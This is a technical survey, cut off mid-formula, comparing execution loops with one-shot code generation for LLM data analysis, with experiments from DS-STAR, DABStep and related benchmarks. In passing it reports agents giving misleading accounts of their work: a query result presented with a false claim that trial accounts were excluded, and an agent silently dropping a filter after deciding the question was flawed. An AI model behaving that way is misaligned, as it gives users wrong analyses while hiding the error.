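# Execution loops versus one-shot code generation in data analysis by language models

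## One-shot code, execution loops and the parts of a data analysis

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. To analyze data with one, people give it a question and a data file and ask for code, usually in Python or the database language SQL, that computes the answer. The model cannot run this code itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, which announced the chatbot's first tools, explains that a language model can only output text and that another process must carry out any instructions in it.

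The model has only its prompt to work from while it writes the code. The prompt normally contains the question, the file's location and some description of its contents, because most data files are too long to include in full. In an example from *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model gets the definitions of the database tables and one row from each. It has to guess the rest, such as whether a price column holds numbers or text with currency signs, whether a blank cell means zero or unknown, and whether a customer appears once or many times. The model also has to decide what the question means. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fail Loudly* that turning a question into code commits the model to a data source, a scope, a meaning for each field and a statistical definition.

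In one-shot generation, the model makes all these commitments in a single response and receives no output from running the code. (The term is unrelated to "one-shot prompting", which means putting one worked example in the prompt.) If the price column contains currency signs, the script crashes on the user's machine and the model never receives the error message.

In an execution loop, the model sees the output of its code before it writes again. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the code and adds the output to the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. When the model requests a tool call, such as running a command, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead. One pass of writing, running and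 reading is called a round, and whatever the run returns is called an observation. Each round adds facts about the file to the prompt but leaves the model itself unchanged.

An observation can be ordinary output as well as an error message. A careful first round might only print the column types and count the missing values. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a query that returns zero rows because of a wrong join or filter. The database reports no error, but the empty table suggests a mistake, so the system investigates and tries again.

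### Five parts of an analysis

Whether seeing the output helps depends on which piece of the work has gone wrong, so it is useful to cut an analysis into pieces first. There is no standard way to do it. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, map 45 systems onto six stages, from business understanding and data acquisition to deployment and monitoring. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) adopts five stages and notes that no lifecycle model has universal acceptance. Both schemes give a lot of room to building predictive models and keeping them in service. For someone who wants a question answered from data, a narrower division works better:

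- Finding the data: deciding which file or table holds the answer. With one spreadsheet this is trivial. OpenAI's internal platform has 70,000 datasets, some of which look alike but differ in whether they include logged-out users, and Xu and colleagues count the search for the right table among the most time-consuming parts of the work.
- Preparing the data: converting types, handling missing values, joining tables, removing rows that do not belong.
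- Choosing a method: deciding which quantity would answer the question. Total revenue and revenue per customer are both easy to compute, and they can point to opposite decisions. Definitions belong here too, such as how far from the mean a value must lie to count as an outlier.
- Computing the result: carrying out the chosen method in code.
- Stating what the result means: the sentence the user reads and acts on.

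Analysts move back and forth between these parts, and the parts overlap. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) mentions a clinical analysis that selects patients by the date of a visit when it should have used the date of diagnosis. This could be called a preparation error, because the analysis keeps the wrong rows, or a method error, because it defines the patient group incorrectly. The choice of label matters little. The distinction between the last part and the other four is more important, because code can load, clean, select and calculate, while the final statement is usually prose that is never executed.

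### Visible, silent and interpretive errors

A visible error is a mistake that the run itself signals, for example by an exception or a missing output file. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical example. The model was asked which variable correlates most strongly with national happiness scores. Its code tried to compute correlations among all the columns, and Python stopped because it could not convert "Switzerland" to a number. In the next round, the model kept only the numeric columns.

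Code with a silent error runs normally but returns a wrong result that looks plausible. Suppose a company wants a figure that excludes trial accounts, but the query lacks that filter and the database returns a number of about the expected size. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes a variant in which the result comes with a false explanation that the query excluded the trial accounts. A user who reads the explanation but not the code will be more confident in the wrong result.

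An interpretive error is a conclusion that does not follow from the result, even when the result is right. In another example from Hu and colleagues, a model fits a straight line relating countries' GDP per capita to their life expectancy score and gets an R-squared of 0.67, meaning that the line accounts for about two thirds of the variation. If the model then wrote that raising a country's income will lengthen its citizens' lives, the claim would be unsupported even though the arithmetic was correct, because a fitted line shows that two quantities move together but not why. Milder interpretations can also be unsupported. The answer in the example calls 0.67 a "poor fit", which many analysts would dispute, and judging the fit requires a cut-off from some other source.

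These differences suggest where a loop should help. A visible error appears in the next observation even if the model did not check for it. A silent error appears only if the model prints something that reveals it, such as a row count that doubled after a join. An interpretive error may not show in any output, because rerunning the regression gives 0.67 again. This argument rests on how a loop works, and only measurement can establish how far it holds. For example, a model that has seen more of the data might well write better conclusions too.

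### Revising with a run and revising without one

In self-repair, a model revises its own code using execution results or its own critique. Running the code gives the model facts that were not in the prompt. When it relies on critique alone, the model rereads its answer, comments on it and rewrites it without any new information about the data.

A worked example from Chen and colleagues contains one error that running the code doesn't reveal and one that it does. The question asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. The first SQL query joins the two conditions with OR. This is a silent error, because the query runs normally and returns a name, George. The model catches it without using the result, by describing in words what the query does and comparing that description with the question. The second query uses AND, which no single order can satisfy, so it returns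 an empty table. The empty result helps the model correct the query, and the third version, which intersects two separate lists of customers, is right.

Self-critique can therefore catch a mismatch between question and code, but it cannot reveal that the status column also contains "shipped" in lower case. Some self-critique resembles execution. In one variant that Chen and colleagues tested, the model narrates the program line by line, but it is predicting what the code would do, and no interpreter runs it.

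The reported gains differ with the feedback available. On Spider, a benchmark of database questions without tests, self-debugging with explanations raised accuracy by 2–3%, and by 9% on the hardest problems. On two programming benchmarks that come with unit tests (small checks that a given input yields a given output), the improvement reached 12%. The Spider prompt also included the first rows of the returned table, so the model did not rely on self-critique alone. Spider is still the closer match to data analysis, where the user has no tests because nobody knows the answer yet. On the code-translation benchmark, the prompt contained all ten unit tests for each problem, and the loop ran until the program passed them. That comes close to oracle feedback, which is computed from the correct answer.

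### How loops became the default

The pattern behind today's loops comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few handwritten examples in which a thought leads to an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation feeds the next thought. For question answering and fact checking, the actions were searches of Wikipedia. ReAct scored higher than step-by-step reasoning without actions on fact checking (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly lower on questions that require combining several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). When the researchers labelled a sample of trajectories from the second task by hand, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures of pure reasoning and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for pure reasoning, and the model frequently got stuck repeating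 the same thoughts and actions. The other tests were text games and web shopping, and none involved data analysis.

Two papers from the spring of 2023 applied the pattern to repairing failed attempts. One was the self-debugging work of Chen and colleagues. The other, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), had the model write a short note on what went wrong and keep it in memory for the next attempt. Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems, using tests that the model wrote itself, where GPT-4 had reached 80%. The paper's 20% gain on Wikipedia questions is less convincing, because after each trial the system checked the answer against an answer key and passed the result to the model, and a user with a real question has no such key.

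The public got an execution loop for data in the same year. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter on 23 March (Willison, *ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). The tool gave ChatGPT a Python session without internet access, accepted file uploads and retained earlier steps in the conversation. OpenAI named data analysis as one of its main uses, and released it more widely to subscribers in July (Datanami, *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’*, 2023). Hu and colleagues call the tool, by then renamed Advanced Data Analysis, the first commercial agent of its kind.

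InfiAgent-DABench, published in January 2024, was among the first benchmarks for data analysis agents. It has 603 questions on 124 data files. Of these, 257 questions on 52 files are public, and later papers mostly use that part. GPT-4 wrote the questions from descriptions of real files on GitHub. OpenAI's data analysis tool supplied the reference answers, and the researchers kept an answer only if three attempts agreed. Human experts then removed about 15% of the items. Each model worked in a ReAct-style loop with a Python sandbox.

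The researchers wanted automatic scoring, and this shaped what the benchmark measures. In a pilot, GPT-4's grades for free-form answers agreed with human experts only 67% of the time, so the researchers rewrote every question to have one short, checkable answer. Each question comes with its file, so the model does not have to find the data. The question also usually prescribes the method, for instance by defining an outlier as a value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The final statement is only a number or a fixed phrase. The benchmark therefore largely tests preparation and computation.

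GPT-4 scored highest of the 34 models, with 78.99% on the public questions. That score is now out of date, since by March 2025 *DatawiseAgent* (2025) had listed a reported 94.93 for another agent, Data Interpreter, running on the newer GPT-4o. The breakdown of failures is less dated. Hu and colleagues counted how often each model received an error message from the interpreter and whether it still got the answer right.

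| Model | Right after an error message | Wrong after an error message | Right, no error message | Wrong, no error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42 | 17 | 161 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 41 | 120 | 60 |
| Qwen-72B | 27 | 69 | 127 | 34 |

GPT-4 recovered from 42 of the 59 cases with an error message, a rate of 71%, while Qwen-72B, an open model, recovered from 28%. Of GPT-4's 54 wrong answers, 37 (69%) came from runs that produced no error message, compared with 59% for GPT-3.5 and 33% for Qwen-72B. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, but the direction makes sense, because as a model gets better at repairing crashes, a larger share of its remaining failures will be ones without an error message. The table doesn't show how much the loop helped, because no model also answered the questions in one shot.

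The loop has since become common. Bolin describes it as the core logic of Codex, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle, in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats until the task is done. Tools built for data science were slower to change. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that most of them still ran code in notebooks with little adaptive feedback. A researcher who wants one-shot generation from a general coding agent now has to take its tools away.

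The fact that execution loops are the default doesn't show that they improve analyses. Xu and colleagues say their loop produces analyses faster and consistently better than manual work, but they publish no comparison, and manual work is a different baseline from a model's own first script. How much does an execution loop improve on one-shot code from the same model, given the same question, the same data and a comparable budget? Which of the five parts of an analysis does it improve?

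## Running an analysis in a loop, step by step

The harness for an execution loop can be very short. The version below leaves out logging and crash handling but has the structure of a working system.

```
session = start_sandbox(data_files)
history = [instructions, question, data_description]

for round in 1 .. max_rounds:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply is an answer:
        if may_submit(reply, history):
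            return reply
        observation = "not accepted, keep working"
    else:
        output = session.run(reply.code, time_limit)
        observation = shorten(output)
    history = update(history, reply, observation)

return "no answer"
```

One-shot generation stops after the first call to the model, before `session.run`. *DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for testing data science agents (an agent is a model together with the harness that lets it act). The model replies in marked blocks, which can hold reasoning, Python code or a final answer, and an answer block ends the loop.

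Most of the design is in four functions: `start_sandbox`, `shorten`, `update` and `may_submit`. Two teams using the same model and question can get quite different results if they implement these functions differently.

### A persistent notebook or a fresh sandbox

A notebook session keeps its variables between rounds. If the model loads a table in round 1, the table is still in memory in round 5, so the new code can be two lines long. If each script instead runs in a fresh process, it has to import its libraries, load the file and repeat the earlier steps.

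*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), which presents a system called ExperiGen, compares fresh execution with a persistent session on a task about fake hotel reviews. Over 150 rounds, fresh execution produced 1,213 errors and the persistent session produced 91. Without persistence, the prompts were also 3.9 times as long and the work took 2.7 times as long. The error gap is a little misleading because most of the errors were references to undefined variables and conflicting definitions, which occur when a model writes code as if the session had persisted. A model that reliably wrote complete scripts would avoid many of these errors but would still have the overhead of repetition.

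A fresh script always begins from the original file, but in a loop the table stays in memory between rounds. If round 3 deletes some rows, every later round works on the smaller table, with no notice in the output. The code from the last round may also fail or give a different answer when someone runs it alone.

Nie and colleagues run each attempt at a task in a new container (an isolated environment with its own files and software) and keep a single notebook session open for the whole attempt. The model can read the data files but cannot change them, and it writes its own files to a separate workspace. A separate process then scores the submission, so nothing left over in the session can affect the grade.

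### What the harness returns

A script that prints a large table can fill the prompt, so the harness has to cut the output. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for replicating social science findings, keeps the first 2,000 lines of an overlong log. This can remove the coefficients and p-values needed to answer the question, so the harness also has the model rewrite its script to print a compact summary, and then reruns the analysis.

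The contents of a summary determine which errors the model can notice. ExperiGen summarizes a table by listing its column names, types and counts of non-empty entries, the mean and quantiles of each numeric column, the most common categories, and a few random rows with text cut to 100 characters. In a table of 50,000 rows, a few random rows would probably not include a stray -99 that stands for "missing", but the column's minimum would show it. The rows and the statistics could both easily fail to show that a patient appears twice.

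These summaries use the format of pandas, the usual Python library for tables, because models' training data contains a lot of pandas output. Given this format instead of raw CSV or JSON, a Qwen3 model had 3.5 times lower perplexity when generating analysis code. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so this result doesn't show whether the code was correct. ExperiGen also stops any run after 30 seconds by default, so an endless calculation can't block the loop.

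### How much history the model keeps

The simplest `update` function appends everything to the prompt. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 data questions from five benchmarks, and the full transcript grew to fourteen times the length of the first prompt. Long prompts cost more, and models can miss information in the middle of them.

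One remedy is to replace the transcript with a working memory that the model rewrites after every step. Sourati and colleagues tested a version that lists the goal, the finished steps, the computed values with their evidence and the open items. It kept prompts at about three times their initial length and changed average accuracy by two points at most. It also raised the cost by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, because every rewrite is another call to the model, and it made some models repeat themselves. GPT-5.5 normally answered one question about stock exchanges in five to seven calls. With the rewritten memory, it had recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it.

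A cheaper method is to delete old observations and keep the rest of the history. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), this method had the lowest cost per task in four of five setups, lower than with model-written summaries. The tasks came from software engineering, and I would be cautious about applying the result to data analysis, where the conclusion may depend on a number in an observation from round 2.

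*StateGuard* (2026) gives the model a compact record of each step's purpose, tool call and result, without the duplicated raw output. The harness can check a result in an isolated environment before it enters the permanent record.

### What permits submission

Under the simplest rule, the loop ends when the model writes an answer. Sourati and colleagues instructed the models to take computed values from executed code, but GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using any tool, and GPT-5.4 answered 24% that way. Across all seven models, answers without tool use were right 7% of the time, compared with 44% for answers written after the model looked at the data. Part of this gap may be due to differences between the models and questions in each group, but GPT-5.5 alone was also more than twice as accurate when it used a tool.

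A harness could reject any answer given before the first run. Sourati and colleagues tried forcing GPT-5.5 to act first, and also tried making it use more calls. Neither change closed more than 37% of the gap to a more elaborate design in which a planner gathers evidence through other model calls. GPT-5.5 would run one action and then repeat its original answer. A stricter rule would accept a number only if it appears in some observation. That would block invented numbers, but it would still accept wrong numbers that the code had computed.

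Rules that check only for working code have a similar weakness. On the harder prediction tasks in DSGym, which come from Kaggle machine learning competitions, the agents produced a valid submission more than 60% of the time but almost never reached medal level. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the agents stopping as soon as their code runs. The remaining option is a verifier that reads the work and judges whether it is good enough. DS-STAR, described below, relies on one.

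### Showing the data and testing the code

In a loop, running code shows the model what the data looks like and tests the code, often in a single run. The script can print column names, typical values and row counts, and the run shows whether the script crashes or returns something odd.

A loop lets the model see the data and test its code, but seeing the data doesn't require a loop. Someone can run a summary script once, paste the output into the prompt and ask for one-shot code. Testing can't be done beforehand because the code has to exist first. If a loop beats a one-shot prompt that contained only column names, the gain may come mostly from the extra facts about the file rather than from revising the code.

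An experiment with ExperiGen nearly isolates the value of seeing data. The system has one part that proposes hypotheses and another that tests them by running code. When the proposing part received only the table's column names and types, with no example rows, accuracy on new data fell from 65.2% to 58.6% on one dataset and from 85.1% to 65.3% on another. The number of statistically significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 5 and from 16 to 4.

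Older evidence points the same way. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *BLADE*, collected the choices that expert analysts considered defensible for 12 research questions. Models that wrote an analysis without exploring the data covered less than 13% of the experts' statistical models and less than 27% of their ways of constructing variables. A ReAct agent with a notebook did consistently better, but it could both inspect the data and test its code, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

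### Eight patients and four scripts

Suppose a study has eight patients. Patients 1 to 4 received a treatment and patients 5 to 8 are controls. In the data file, -99 marks a missing score, and someone entered patient 3 twice.

| Group | Scores in the file |
|---|---|
| Treated | 12 (patient 1), 14 (patient 2), 16 (patient 3), 16 (patient 3 again), -99 (patient 4) |
| Control | 10 (patient 5), 11 (patient 6), 12 (patient 7), 11 (patient 8) |

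The user asks how much higher the treated patients scored on average. The prompt includes the number of patients, eight, but no column names.

In script 1, the model guesses that the group column is named `treatment`. The column is named `group`, so Python raises an exception. One-shot generation would end here, but in the loop the model prints the column names and tries again.

Script 2 runs without raising an exception. It averages the five treated rows, including the -99, and gets -8.2. The control mean is 11, so the difference is -19.2. A harness that checks only for exceptions would let the model submit the claim that treated patients scored 19 points lower. A model that reads the treated mean has a fair chance of catching the mistake, because an average can't be negative when every real score is between 10 and 16.

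Script 3 drops the -99. The treated mean becomes 14.5 and the difference 3.5, which is also wrong but looks plausible. The model will notice the error only if it counts the rows in the file and finds 9 instead of 8.

Even this check can fail if the model counts rows in the cleaned table in memory instead of the original file, which is an easy mistake in a persistent notebook. After script 3 drops the -99, the cleaned table has 8 rows, which matches the number of patients and seems to confirm the wrong result. Counting distinct patients would be safer, because those rows cover only 7 of the patients.

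Script 4 removes the repeated row. The treated mean is now 14, and the difference is the correct 3.0.

| Script | Treated mean | Difference | What could alert the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | An exception |
| 2 | -8.2 | -19.2 | An implausible number |
| 3 | 14.5 | 3.5 | A row count of 9, if the model asks for it |
| 4 | 14.0 | 3.0 | No error left in the calculation |

Testing the code exposed the wrong column name and the absurd average, but the output of script 3 was plausible, so testing would never have exposed the duplicate. To find the duplicate, the model had to look at the data again and know from the prompt that the study had eight patients.

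Now suppose the patients chose whether to take the treatment. The model still can't conclude that the treatment raises scores by 3, because the patients who chose it may have been healthier or more motivated to begin with and might have scored higher anyway. Another script could estimate the uncertainty of the 3.0 (its standard error is about 1.2), but no script can determine from these columns how the patients came to be in their groups, since a randomized trial could have produced the identical file. Running code won't reveal the mistake, and the model can avoid it only by using information about the study's design.

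### DS-STAR, a fuller design

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, add several parts to the basic loop. Their system, from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, divides the work among separate calls to a model, each with its own prompt. In the main experiments the model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The procedure goes as follows:

1. For every data file, the model writes a script that loads the file and prints its main properties. The printed output becomes the file's description. With more than 100 files, a search step selects the descriptions closest to the question.
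2. A planner reads the question and the descriptions and writes only the first step of a plan, such as loading a certain file.
3. A coder turns the plan so far into a script, and the harness runs it. If the script crashes, a debugger repairs it using the error message and the file descriptions.
4. A verifier reads the question, the plan, the code and the output, and judges whether the plan is sufficient to answer the question.
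5. If it is insufficient, a router decides whether the plan is merely incomplete or contains a wrong step. For an incomplete plan, the planner adds a step. For a wrong step, the system deletes that step and everything after it, and the planner writes a new one.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the verifier accepts the plan or the system reaches its limit of 20 rounds. A last call then formats the answer as required. The system deletes a faulty step instead of correcting it because Nam and colleagues found that direct corrections tended to be overly complicated and that the router often flagged them again in the next round.

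In terms of the earlier pseudocode, step 1 shows the model much of the data before the first round, and the verifier serves as `may_submit`. One sample description that Nam and colleagues print, for a spreadsheet of protein measurements, lists the number of rows, the column types, the first and last rows, summary statistics and the number of distinct values in each column. A similar description of the eight-patient file would show a minimum of -99, and 9 rows but only 8 distinct patients. The prompt would then contain everything needed to avoid scripts 1 to 3, although the model would still have to use it.

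Nam and colleagues give an example of what can happen without a description of the data files. The question was about one merchant's "NexPay" transactions. A ReAct agent could not match the name to anything in the payment data, so it wrote the comment "I will assume that the question is flawed" in its code and dropped the filter. The code raised no exception, but the answer was wrong. DS-STAR used its description of the files to find that NexPay is a value in the card scheme column.

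### DS-STAR's results on DABStep

The main test was DABStep, a benchmark that the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face introduced in *DABstep* (2025). It has 72 easy and 378 hard questions about one set of seven files, and its answers are hidden. The companies' *DABStep Leaderboard* checks whether each submitted answer matches a single correct answer almost exactly, so a well-reasoned analysis with a wrong final number gets no credit.

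The hard questions depend mostly on documentation. Ye (2026) explains in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* that an empty field in the table of fee rules means the rule applies to every value, a convention documented only in the manual. Someone who treats the empty field as unknown will write reasonable code and get what Ye calls a "clean, wrong number".

These are the percentages of correct answers that Nam and colleagues report for systems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with their ablations, in which they remove or weaken one component at a time:

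| System | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model-only | 66.67 | 12.70 |
| ReAct | 69.44 | 10.05 |
| DA-Agent, an earlier data science agent | 68.06 | 22.49 |
| DS-STAR without file descriptions | 75.00 | 26.98 |
| DS-STAR without the verifier | 83.33 | 34.66 |
| DS-STAR without the router | 79.17 | 39.95 |
| DS-STAR with a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) as verifier | 83.33 | 42.59 |
| DS-STAR with a verifier that reads only the question and plan | 83.33 | 43.92 |
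| DS-STAR, complete | 87.50 | 45.24 |

The main result, the rise from 12.70% to 45.24% on hard questions, does not cleanly measure the effect of using a loop instead of one-shot code. ReAct is also an execution loop and used the same model, but it scored 10.05%, so a loop alone was not enough on these questions. The "model-only" label is also doubtful. Nam and colleagues list o4-mini as "model-only" with scores of 76.39% and 14.55%, but Ye gives the same two figures for the strongest agent in the original DABStep paper. Some "model-only" entries may therefore have run code.

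Removing the file descriptions hurt accuracy the most. On hard questions it fell to 26.98%, or 69 fewer correct answers out of 378. This fits the benchmark, since the descriptions cover the manual as well as the tables. Ye's own experiment supports the idea that documentation is the bottleneck. Ye gave agents tools for looking up definitions and rules, and compared the full documents with versions that had their text removed. The text raised accuracy on hard questions by 26 to 36 points for each of four models. The tools without the text added 0 to 5 points for two smaller models and 14 to 15 for two frontier ones. But Ye also found that pasting the same knowledge into the prompt worked much worse than letting the agent look it up, and for one model it was no better than giving the schema alone. DS-STAR puts its descriptions in the prompt, so it is hard to say how much of its gain comes from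 the manual and how much from simpler facts such as where to find NexPay.

In the ablation without the verifier, the system writes the whole plan at once instead of step by step, and it accepts the result if the code runs. Either change, or both, could explain the fall to 34.66%. The variants with a weaker verifier are more informative. Withholding both the code and its output from the verifier lowered the score on hard questions by only 1.3 points, or five answers. The verifier therefore seems to help mostly by detecting plans that leave out part of the question, and much less by checking the computed result. That would leave silent errors largely unchecked. Sourati and colleagues found something similar in a different system with newer models, where the verifier approved 87% of the strongest models' wrong answers.

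Without the router, the system can only add steps, and accuracy on hard questions drops by 5.3 points, or 20 answers. I would not rely on differences of this size, because the questions are far from independent. Ye counts only 113 distinct question shapes in the benchmark, and 12 of them account for half the questions, so misreading one rule can affect many answers at once.

DS-STAR also costs more than a plain loop like ReAct. On ten development questions, it averaged 12.7 model calls, $0.23 and 176 seconds per question, against 7.1 calls, $0.09 and 73 seconds for ReAct. Most of the difference comes from the file descriptions, which lengthen every prompt. The two were therefore not compared on equal budgets, though spending two and a half times as much on ReAct seems unlikely to have raised its score from 10% to 45%.

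DS-STAR's advantage carries over to another model but shrinks on other benchmarks. With the open model DeepSeek-V3, DS-STAR correctly answered 28.57% of the hard DABStep questions, compared with 5.56% for ReAct. On KramaBench, where the system must first find the right files among as many as 1,556, DS-STAR scored 44.69% to DA-Agent's 39.79%. Supplying the relevant files raised DS-STAR's score to 52.55%, so finding the data accounted for some of its failures. On DA-Code, a broader set of data science tasks, DS-STAR led DA-Agent by 1.5 points.

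Later systems have passed these scores. *Data Agents* (2026) reports 50.79% on the hard questions, and Ye reports a top score of 89.95% on the validated leaderboard. The top system's developers prepared helper functions in advance and checked them against the benchmark's correct answers. This works well when a few types of question recur, but it would help much less with unanticipated questions.

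Newer models may also get less from written descriptions of the data, DS-STAR's most valuable component. Sourati and colleagues gave their models such descriptions, with an instruction to verify every entry. The two models that tended to give up early gained 4.6 points on average, while the three strongest lost 0.4. The descriptions were rarely wrong. Of 100 cases where a strong model's answer went from right to wrong, the description had misled the model in 2, and the model had stopped checking the data in 25. On the runs where the strong models no longer used their tools, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

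## Comparing a loop with one-shot generation fairly

When a model scores higher in a loop than with one-shot code, the gain may come from revising the code after a run. It may also come from seeing more of the data, having more time to reason, or getting more attempts at the question.

Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without an execution loop on 17 business prediction tasks. In the one-shot version, the model got the task description and a preview of the files, including the column names and first four rows of each table, and wrote one complete script. In the loop version, they ran it in three tools where it could execute and revise code for up to ten minutes. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on rank among competing human teams. The model scored 0.391 with one-shot scripts and 0.382, 0.458 and 0.510 in the three tools.

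The loop's contribution to these numbers is hard to isolate. The researchers turned off extended reasoning for the one-shot scripts wherever the provider allowed it, and they describe no such limit for the tools. When a one-shot script crashed, they fixed file paths, syntax errors and column names by hand, which is a good part of what a loop does. The tools could submit predictions more than once, and the researchers kept the best score. Some of these choices favor the loop and others favor one-shot generation, and their effects can't be separated afterward. Two of the researchers are also affiliated with the company behind the top-scoring tool.

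### What a fair test holds fixed

- The model, down to the version and sampling settings.
- The prompt, apart from the lines that explain how to use the tools. Even helpful advice can tilt a comparison. When Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, cut the detailed instructions and worked examples from two versions of a database agent, one version lost 4 points and the other lost nothing.
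- Information about the data, including documentation as well as the contents of the files.
- Reasoning effort, a setting on many current models that controls how much they work through a problem before answering.
- Total cost. A loop pays for the whole prompt again in every round, and *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) adds the waiting time and the upkeep of a working environment to the bill.

Compute is the hardest of these factors to equalize, because a one-shot attempt uses less of it than a loop. Researchers usually compensate by allowing more one-shot attempts, until both methods use about the same amount.

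*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared retries with and without feedback on 378 small programming tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of them at the first try. With up to eight retries, each showing the model its failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. But when the retries only repeated the original prompt, the model reached 74.9% and wrote about half as many tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were statistically tied. Verma also cites an earlier finding by Olausson and colleagues that self-repair often does no better than extra independent samples.

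These are small models, and the system decided when to stop retrying by using the same tests that scored the programs. Without such tests, a data analyst who repeated the prompt would get several answers with no indication of which is right. The experiment still shows that a loop's advantage over a single attempt can come entirely from the extra attempts.

### Seeing the data and revising the code

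In the eight-patient example, the loop recovered from a wrong guess at a column name, but one more line in a one-shot prompt, listing the column names, would have prevented the mistake. A test that omits the names from the one-shot prompt therefore overstates the loop's benefit by including the benefit of seeing the data.

Describing the database in the prompt can improve a model's answers substantially. *text2ql* (2026) varied only this description and measured how many answers on the Spider benchmark matched the reference exactly. The share was 43.6% without a description, 52.4% with the names of the tables and other entities, and 62.0% with a full description that included alternative names for fields and values.

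The remedy is a third condition, in which the model writes one-shot code from a data profile, a summary of the files like the descriptions in DS-STAR. A fixed script produces the profile before any model call, and the same text goes into the one-shot prompt and the loop's first prompt. The total difference splits into two parts:

```
loop - bare one-shot = (loop - profiled one-shot)
                     + (profiled one-shot - bare one-shot)
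```

The second part is the value of the profile. The first is what the loop adds for a model that already has it.

Khoeurn and colleagues used the same arithmetic to study one tool of a database agent. The tool translated structured requests into SQL, and its output was also the only place where the agent could see the real column names, so removing the tool took away both the translation and the names. To separate the two, they built a third version that replaced the tool with a lookup that only returned the names. On 197 tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full agent solved 64.8%, the agent without the tool 58.2%, and the agent with the lookup 83.1%. Seeing the names therefore raised the score by 24.9 points, and the translator lowered it by 18.3. Comparing only the first two versions would have shown just the net gain of 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

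A further test replaced every table and column name in another set of databases with a meaningless code. The agent without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, while the agent with it barely changed. This made the translator look indispensable, although it had not become any more useful. The translator is not an execution loop, so these results don't directly measure the effect of loops. But a benchmark with cryptic column names would exaggerate a loop's advantage in the same way if the one-shot model had to guess what the names meant.

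The researchers also checked whether the two versions had the same information. They counted the real columns whose names had appeared before the final query, and on one set of databases the average was 19.7 for both the translator and the lookup. Anyone comparing a loop with profiled one-shot code can run a similar count from the logs.

A profile can't cover everything the model might look up in a loop. A stricter control would let the model query the data freely and then write the final script without running it. The remaining gap between this control and the full loop would be the value of testing the code. One variant of *RelAgent* (2026), a system that writes prediction programs for databases, comes close to this design. The variant has no tools for validating a program and must output the final version directly.

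*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) compares single-shot programs with both the first draft written in the harness and the version revised after trial runs. Its agents write programs that have to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The single-shot prompt contained everything the coding agent knew at the start. The first draft beat the single-shot program in only 8 of 30 comparisons, but the revised version beat it in 25. Access to the harness did little without revision. The revised programs also took more attempts, so the comparison did not equalize compute.

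### Pass@k, Pass^k and best-of-k

Models often answer the same question differently from run to run, so a fair test requires repeating each condition and having a way to summarize the results. For a loop, one attempt is a complete run from the question to the submitted answer, however many rounds it takes. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) observes that an engineer runs an agent once and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best output.

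Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 - (1 - p)^k. Pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, is p^k. In practice p is unknown, and a researcher has n trials with c successes. *τ-bench* (2024), which introduced Pass^k, gives unbiased estimates for one question, to average over all questions:

```
Pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)
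Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and it is zero when k is larger than n.

The same five trials can yield a score of 10%, 60% or 100%, depending on the metric. If three of the five succeed, the success rate per attempt is 60%. There are ten ways to pick three of the five trials. Every pick contains at least one success, because only two trials failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick contains all three successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

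The 100% doesn't mean that three new attempts are certain to include a success. If p really is 0.6, the true values are 93.6% for Pass@3 and 21.6% for Pass^3. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the standard error of Pass@k. The same kind of calculation for Pass^3, with five trials and p at 0.6, gives a standard error of about 28 points on a single question, which is larger than the true value. Averaging over many questions reduces the error. The unbiased Pass^k estimate is also zero whenever a question has fewer than k successes, so *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports (c/n)^k instead, which gives 21.6% here but tends to be too high.

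Best-of-k means generating k independent answers and submitting one. Its accuracy depends on whoever or whatever makes the choice:

```
Best-of-k = Pass@k × s
```

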